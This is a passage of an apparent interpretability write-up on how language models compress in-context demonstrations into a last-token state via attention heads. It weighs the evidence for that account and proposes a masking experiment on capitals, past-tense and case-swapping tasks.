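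A more modest version of the claim fits the evidence well. When all the demonstrations show the same familiar, short operation, a small set of attention heads gathers information from them at the token just before the answer. From the middle layers up, that token's state influences the next word more than the demonstrations do. The state specifies the format as well as the rule, and may cover only the next part of the answer. The experiments on additivity suggest that it can also be a weighted sum of contributions from the individual demonstrations.

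The claim about relative influence is the weakest part of this version. It rests mainly on the conflict test, which covered three pairs of easy tasks, and the head-disabling experiments support it only indirectly. An easy way to test this version would be to hide the demonstrations from the last token above the injection layer. Accuracy should hardly change on capitals or past tenses, but it should fall sharply on case-swapping if the model has to use individual demonstrations in those layers. If accuracy on case-swapping didn't fall, the last token must already hold the two-way rule, and the poor results with injected vectors would need another explanation.
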